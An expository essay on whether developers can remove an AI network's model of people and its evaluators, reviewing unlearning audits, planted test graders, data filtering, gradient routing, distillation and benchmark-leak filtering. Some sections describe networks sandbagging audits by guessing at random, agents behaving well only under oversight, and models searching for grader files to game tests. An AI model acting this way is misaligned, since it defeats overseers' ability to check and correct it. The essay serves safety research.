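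Christiano considered training the adversary from scratch to answer questions about people. The adversary would then learn about people from its own training, and again nobody could tell whether its answers came from that training or from the AI. Limiting its training time or computing power would keep it from learning much, but a weak adversary is easy to fool, and the AI might keep the information in a form that it can read and the adversary cannot. Control tasks and reference models make it easier to tell where a probe's answers come from, but they don't solve the problem of information the probe can't read, so an auditor has to choose how much of each problem to accept.

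He also objected to the aim itself. Safety that depends on keeping a fixed set of facts from an increasingly capable system resembles *security through obscurity*, in which a system is safe only while nobody learns how it works. Some information always leaks, because everything people make contains some evidence of how they think. He thought moderate leakage might be harmless but was uncomfortable relying on that, and preferred methods that would work even if the AI had a good model of people.

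A passed audit therefore covers only one set of weights and the kinds of prompt that the auditors tried. A network that reasons better might rebuild the model of people from clues that this one does not use. If it works out how engineers respond to a confident summary, nobody can change that response the way a software company can change a leaked key. The objection seems much stronger against relying on ignorance of people in general assistants that their developers keep improving than in a transit planner with fixed weights, whose developer can repeat the audit before each new use.

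### When the network models its testers

A network that still has a model of its evaluators could use it to pass an audit meant to check that the model is gone. Suppose the auditor asks which of two designs the engineers would prefer. The network may infer the question's purpose, work out that the desired result is 50% accuracy, and answer at random.

Behavioural tests are the most vulnerable to a network that hides what it knows. A score of 20% on two-option questions would expose it, because scoring that far below chance requires knowing the answers, but random guessing would look exactly like ignorance. Probes don't depend on the network's cooperation, but Donnelly and colleagues found that theirs could not reliably detect a network's recognition of tests after training had removed it from the written reasoning.

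Relearning is harder to game, because training on the accessible half of the facts pushes the weights towards right answers whatever the network was doing before. It recovered most of the birthdays that Deeb and Roger had trained a network to hide. However, that network hid facts because it was trained to, and relearning might recover less from one that worked out for itself when to hide them. An auditor can also use steering to suppress evaluation awareness during the tests, as Anthropic did when it checked whether Opus 4.5 was hiding its knowledge of biology, though unchanged scores might mean only that the steering failed to suppress that awareness.

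The most reliable evidence probably comes from work that doesn't look like a test. The developer could give the network pairs of ordinary design briefs that differ only in which of two engineers, with opposite tastes, is named as the reviewer. Somebody who knows both engineers then tries to match each design to its reviewer. If they are right much more than half the time, the network is still tailoring its designs to the reviewer, regardless of how it answers direct questions about them.

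### Planting an invented evaluator

Most of these difficulties come from not knowing what the network originally knew. A developer can avoid this problem by planting the knowledge. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues planted knowledge of invented biases in a reward model, a program that scores a network's answers during training. Planting knowledge would also be a good way to test methods for removing evaluator models, though nobody seems to have tried this.

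The developer invents a grader, such as a Mr Pell who reviews transit designs, and gives him 40 tastes by tossing a coin for each. One toss decides whether he prefers maps with north or south at the top, and another decides whether he likes costs in a table or in a sentence. The developer trains one copy of a network on documents that describe Mr Pell, and a second copy on the same documents with every taste reversed. Before removing anything, the developer checks that each copy has learned the tastes and that its designs reflect them. After unlearning, the auditor retrains both copies on 20 of the tastes and tests them on the other 20.

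Because the coins were independent, neither 20 of the tastes nor general knowledge about people gives any clue to the rest. A network that has lost them should get about 10 of the 20 tested right, and would get 15 or more by luck only about 2% of the time. The two copies also come close to the strict definition of removal, since they learned different answers. If any test can show which copy learned which version, the method has left some of that knowledge behind. The random tastes also answer Christiano's problem in a small way, because even complete knowledge of real people would not help an adversary work out what Mr Pell likes.

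*Believe It or Not* (2025) studies how to plant false facts with synthetic documents. It reports that the documents work best when they agree with one another and state the facts directly, and that looking like credible sources makes little difference.

Coin tosses make the test clean but less realistic. Real graders' tastes are coherent, and a network learns them mostly from verdicts, not from descriptions. A harder version would train the network on thousands of scores from a program with Mr Pell's tastes and never mention him. When the network sees the documents also matters, because the invented birthdays were much easier to remove than facts from original training. Mixing the documents into the original training of a small network would be better than adding them at the end.

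A method that can't remove the network's model of Mr Pell is unlikely to remove its model of a company's real raters, whose preferences are older, more numerous and tied to much else the network has learned. Because Mr Pell is the easiest case, a developer whose method does remove him would still have to run the relearning test on the real evaluator model, and would need a reference model to do so.

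## Retraining without the material

If a little retraining brings the knowledge back after every edit, a developer can instead train a new network that never learns it. This makes more sense than another edit when suppression is not enough, as with released weights, or when every lasting edit leaves the network barely able to write.

Retraining also produces the reference model needed to verify an edit. Few developers can afford to train a full-size one just for testing, but they can train two small networks, one with the material and one without, and use them to choose an editing method. The comparison is reliable only if the data was filtered accurately. If the filter missed a tenth of the relevant documents, the reference model learned from them too, and an edited network that kept the same knowledge will wrongly appear to have lost it.

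### Filtering the training data

The simplest route is to leave the documents out. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, did this for biology that could help somebody build a weapon. Their filter had two stages:

1. A language model listed key terms, such as "pathogen", from 24,453 documents on the subject. A program then searched all the training data for these terms. About 92% of documents passed this stage and needed no further check.
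2. A small classifier, trained on 198,184 labelled documents, read the rest and rejected those it judged hazardous.

One study trained networks with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each, with and without filtering. The filter first flagged documents, then used a classifier to decide which to drop. The strictest version skipped the classifier and dropped every flagged document, which was 8.4% of the main training data. The filtered networks did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests. On hazardous questions that did not show the answer options, they did no better than chance.

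The classifier used only 0.83% as much computation as training did. That figure somewhat understates what filtering required, because the whole filtering run occupied 80 Nvidia H100 processors for a day and a half, or 2,880 processor-hours. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) put a training run of the same size at about 20,000 processor-hours. By either measure, the new training run takes most of the computing time.

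To test relearning, O'Brien and colleagues trained the filtered networks on about 300 million tokens of hazardous biology over 10,000 steps. The networks withstood more than ten times as much of this training as networks with the best safeguards added afterwards. Training on unrelated Wikipedia text restored none of the hazardous knowledge, though it quickly undid *circuit breaking*, a method that scrambles a network's activations on hazardous text. The attack took only 17 hours on two processors, so the computing power it needs is not a barrier. The researchers think the difficulty of getting good data might be, since the hazardous-knowledge dataset that supplied their attack texts and questions cost over $200,000 to make.

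The filtered networks could still use hazardous information in the prompt. They answered questions about a paper well when the researchers included its abstract.

### Confining knowledge to removable parameters

Filters also make mistakes. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that the biology classifier O'Brien and colleagues used caught 98% of hazardous documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. A filter that flags fewer documents will miss more of the hazardous ones.

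*Gradient routing* copes with such mistakes by training on everything and controlling where the network stores it. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, blocked some gradients during training so that chosen examples could change only chosen weights, which they could later delete. In one experiment, they routed a single word, "California", to one number in a network's activations. That number also came to represent Oregon, Texas and Sacramento, which they had not routed, an effect they call *absorption*. Once part of a network has useful features for a subject, the network uses them on related text and is less likely to learn the subject again elsewhere.

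Their largest test used a network with 0.7 billion parameters. They routed 20 words about viruses and cells to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers, then deleted those neurons. At first, the deletion hurt prediction of ordinary text more than prediction of hazardous biology, but 32 steps of training on ordinary text repaired most of the harm. After the researchers retrained the network on two hazardous documents, perplexity on hazardous biology was still about 20% higher than before the deletion, compared with 3% on ordinary text. This difference is modest for a method that requires a whole training run.

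Shilov and colleagues developed a stronger version, *selective gradient masking*:

1. The developer reserves a small part of every layer, in one case 1 of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 neurons.
2. On text labelled as belonging to the unwanted subject, the network predicts with all its weights, but the training program changes only the reserved ones.
3. On text labelled as unrelated, the program switches the reserved weights off, so that the rest of the network learns to manage without them.
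4. On text without a confident label, training proceeds as usual.
5. At the end, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

They used masking to remove biology from a network with 254 million parameters trained on English Wikipedia. The network needed 5 or 6% more computation to reach the same performance on general topics as an ordinary network. It had to train on 92 million tokens of biology text to match an ordinary network's performance on biology, compared with 13 million after unlearning with RMU. A strict filter, which also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science from the training data, did exactly as well as masking.

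In a smaller test, the researchers removed Spanish from a network trained on English and Spanish children's stories, leaving a fifth of the Spanish text unlabelled. The remaining weights learned about as much Spanish from those 144 million unlabelled tokens as they would have from 965,000 tokens in ordinary training, which is less than 1% as many. If a filter had missed the same text, the network would have trained on all of it as usual. Less Spanish leaked into the remaining weights of larger networks, but the largest in that comparison had only 64 million parameters.

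### Distilling an edited network

The third route starts from a network that the developer has already edited. In *distillation*, a *student* network learns to reproduce the outputs of a *teacher* network. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) first suppressed unwanted knowledge in a network by ordinary unlearning, then trained a student with random starting weights to copy that network's outputs. Knowledge that remains in the teacher's weights but never affects its outputs should not reach the student.

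One of their experiments shows why the fresh weights matter. They trained a small network on English and Korean, and another on English only. They then trained the bilingual network to copy the English-only network's outputs on text in both languages, until the two behaved almost identically. When they retrained both on Korean, the formerly bilingual network learned it much faster. A third network, which had started from random weights and learned to copy the same outputs, was about as slow as the English-only network. So matching a reference model's outputs, even almost exactly, does not prove removal.

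Distilling into a completely fresh network costs about as much as training one. Lee and colleagues therefore tried damaging the edited network's weights and then repairing them by distillation:

$$\theta_{\text{student}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{edited}} + \alpha\beta N,$$

where $N$ is a set of random weights, $\beta$ sets their size, and $\alpha$ sets how much of the old network to destroy. At $\alpha = 0$ the student is the edited network itself, and at $\alpha = 1$ nothing of it is left. Larger values of $\alpha$ made the student more resistant to relearning but took longer to repair. At its strongest, the method resisted relearning as well as a network trained on perfectly filtered data, with 60–80% of the computation and labels for only 0.01% of the training data.

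Results were weaker when the researchers tried to remove hazardous knowledge from Gemma-2-2B, a model released by Google. The model relearned the knowledge more slowly, but its MMLU score fell by 4.88%, and other methods had a similar tradeoff. The researchers suspect that they used too little text to repair the network, only 0.015% of the amount used in its original training.

| Route | What the developer must label | Computation | Resistance to relearning |
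|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | All the training data, by machine | A full training run, plus the filter | Over 10 times that of safeguards added later |
| Selective gradient masking | Part of the training data | A full training run, plus 5–6% | 7 times that of RMU, and equal to strict filtering |
| Damage and distillation | A few examples | 60–80% of a full training run | Up to that of perfect filtering in small networks |

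These multiples come from networks of very different sizes and from different tests, so they do not rank the routes against one another.

### Whether the routes work for models of people

A program can find texts on hazardous biology by searching for words like "pathogen", and it could find much of academic psychology the same way. But theory of mind has no distinctive vocabulary to search for, and a filter that removed every text that teaches it would leave little except texts that don't involve people, such as parts lists and tide tables.

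O'Brien and colleagues expect filtering to work for precise knowledge that comes from a small share of the documents. They doubt it works for general tendencies, and point out that networks other researchers had trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to provoke into harmful answers. Theory of mind is a skill rather than a tendency, but networks learn it from evidence that is just as scattered as the evidence for tendencies.

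Even if a developer managed to remove a network's theory of mind, the removal would be much less durable than removing its knowledge of hazardous biology, because someone could restore theory of mind with a few novels instead of specialised texts. A customer who fine-tuned the network on their company's emails might restore some of it without meaning to.

Absorption makes gradient routing look more promising, because the developer would not have to label every passage that involves a belief. Labeling a few thousand false-belief stories might be enough to concentrate the whole ability to model beliefs in the reserved weights. But in the third step of selective gradient masking, the network must predict unrelated text with the reserved weights switched off. Although a network can predict English stories without knowing Spanish, it cannot predict ordinary English well without some idea of what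 the authors and characters believe, so the remaining weights would also learn to model people. To prevent this, the developer would need a large supply of text to which nobody's beliefs are relevant.

Distillation seems the best suited of the three, because the developer does not have to sort the text. But the edit to the teacher must hold on every text that the student learns from. If the teacher fails at false-belief stories but still uses its model of people to continue a newspaper article, the student will learn that model from the article. When Lee and colleagues used RMU on multiplication and division, it only partly suppressed the teacher's ability to do them, and the student resisted relearning less well than students of better-edited teachers.

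Researchers could distil a network with the belief router of Steele and colleagues projected out, since that edit can stay active on every input. If the student then learned to attribute beliefs as slowly as a network that had never learned to, this would be the first good evidence that distillation can turn suppression of a human model into removal.

The experiment most relevant to models of evaluators used a toy environment. Cloud and colleagues trained an agent to move around a grid of 25 squares containing a diamond, which they wanted it to reach, and a ghost, which they wanted it to avoid. The training program could tell the diamond from the ghost only in some episodes, and the agent could see which squares were under oversight. With ordinary training, the agent learned to avoid the ghost under oversight and to go to a nearby ghost otherwise, much like a network that behaves well only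 when it recognises a test.

The researchers then gave the agent two modules. When an overseen episode ended at the diamond, only the first module learned from it, and when one ended at the ghost, only the second did. The whole agent learned from the other episodes. Afterwards, the researchers let the first module control the agent. With 5% of the squares overseen, it did about as well as agents trained by other methods with six times as much oversight. It could still see where the oversight was, but what it had learned about reaching ghosts was now in a module that the researchers could turn off. For a developer worried about what a model learns about its evaluators, separating the bad behaviour like this may be more practical than removing the model's knowledge that somebody is watching. This would be much harder with a language model, though, because the training program would have to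 identify some episodes in which the model had exploited its grader.

### Training only on technical problems

The most extreme form of filtering is to give the network no human text at all. In a 2020 overview of 11 proposals for safe advanced AI, Hubinger described *STEM AI*, a system trained only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics. Its developers would also inspect its internals to check that it was not reasoning about anything else. Such a system might be very good at designing materials or proving theorems but know too little about people to deceive them.

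The main objection to this approach is that technical problems reveal things about the people who made them, a point *Thoughts on Human Models* makes about puzzles. A physics exercise whose numbers cancel neatly comes from someone who expected the reader to work by hand. The height of a handrail reveals the height of the people who use it. Computer code reveals even more, since comments show what programmers expect their colleagues to misunderstand, and tests show what programmers check and what they don't.

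Some of these leaks matter more than others. Knowing what reviewers leave unchecked would help a system get a bad transit design past its engineers, but knowing how tall people are would hardly help. A developer could therefore keep the bridges in the training data and drop the test programs. Feedback is a greater difficulty, because engineers who score the designs also teach the system what they approve of. Christiano pointed out that training a system on people's answers may give it enough information to work out how they see the world. A program can check proofs without this problem, but no program can check whether a transit system suits its passengers.

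*Thoughts on Human Models* suggests training in virtual worlds, which contain fewer traces of people than text or video. It also advises designers to decide early whether a system will model people, on the grounds that human modelling is best done either very well or not at all. This all-or-nothing rule seems too strict. A transit-planning system can usefully model how far passengers will walk to a stop without modelling the engineers who review its plans.

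### Filtering text about tests and graders

A narrower filter would drop only documents about how developers train and test AI. *The case for removing AI alignment and ML from the training dataset* (2023) proposes this so that a misaligned system would know less about its own workings and the methods for catching it. It argues that little would be lost, because such documents make up a tiny fraction of a dataset with trillions of tokens.

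Tice and colleagues took a broader approach, removing most discussion of AI, along with stories about malevolent machines, from the training data of a 6.9-billion-parameter network. Their list of terms flagged 9.3% of the main training data. They asked the network what an AI assistant would do in 2,671 situations, each with one good and one bad option. The filtered network chose the bad option 31% of the time, compared with 45% for an unfiltered one. Guessing would give 50%, so the unfiltered network may have favored the good option only slightly. Adding invented documents about well-behaved AI, which made up about 1% of the training data, reduced the rate much more than filtering did, to 9%.

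These questions measure what the network expects an AI to do, not whether it recognises a test. Heidari and colleagues found that base models can already tell test prompts from ordinary ones to some degree. A filter like this one should weaken that ability if networks learn it from articles about AI benchmarks, but would leave most of it intact if they learn it from school exams and quiz books, which are surely a much larger source. Tice and colleagues have published their models, so somebody could settle the question fairly easily by running the same probe on the filtered and unfiltered networks.

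Another objection is that a network without this material may be harder to train well. A network that has never read about *reward hacking*, or exploiting flaws in a scoring system, may stumble on it less often, but it will also be less able to recognize it as wrong. One result from Tice and colleagues also suggests this. They trained another network on extra documents about misbehaving AI. It behaved worse than the unfiltered network before further training but better after the same safety training, perhaps because the training had a clearer target.

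Knowledge of particular graders is a better target for a filter because some of it is in identifiable files. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports results for Kimi K3.1, a Chinese language model, on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. In 23.3% of attempts, the model's output included grading rules found only in the benchmark's hidden tests, while its predecessor's output never did. The rules could not have been inferred from the tasks, so the tests were presumably in the model's training data.

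Developers already remove such files to keep their test scores valid. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, says the developers searched for text overlapping with 18 benchmarks and dropped 88,625 documents as a result. Even the worst-affected dataset lost only 0.026% of its documents, so the loss of training data is negligible. But because the search looks for copies of test questions, it would miss blog posts about what graders tend to reward, and a network can learn a lot about graders from those posts.

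Filtering the original training text would not prevent a network from learning about graders, because it also learns about them from being graded. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* summarises a talk in which Hobbhahn describes models that search for files with names like "grader.py" and reason about what the grader wants. The measured rate of evaluation awareness was 1–2% in Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6% in experimental models trained by reinforcement learning.

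However, this later knowledge takes the least compute to remove by retraining. The developer can return to the base model, saved before any grader had scored it, and repeat only the later training with different graders. Tice and colleagues fine-tuned their models on about 4 billion tokens of example conversations, less than 1% of the 550 billion tokens used before that. Leading developers use a much larger share of their training compute for reinforcement learning, but they would still avoid repeating the original training. Repeating the later training without one grader would also produce a reference model for that grader, with less compute than full retraining. The new network would not have learned that grader's particular preferences, though it would still have learned from human writing what graders usually like.
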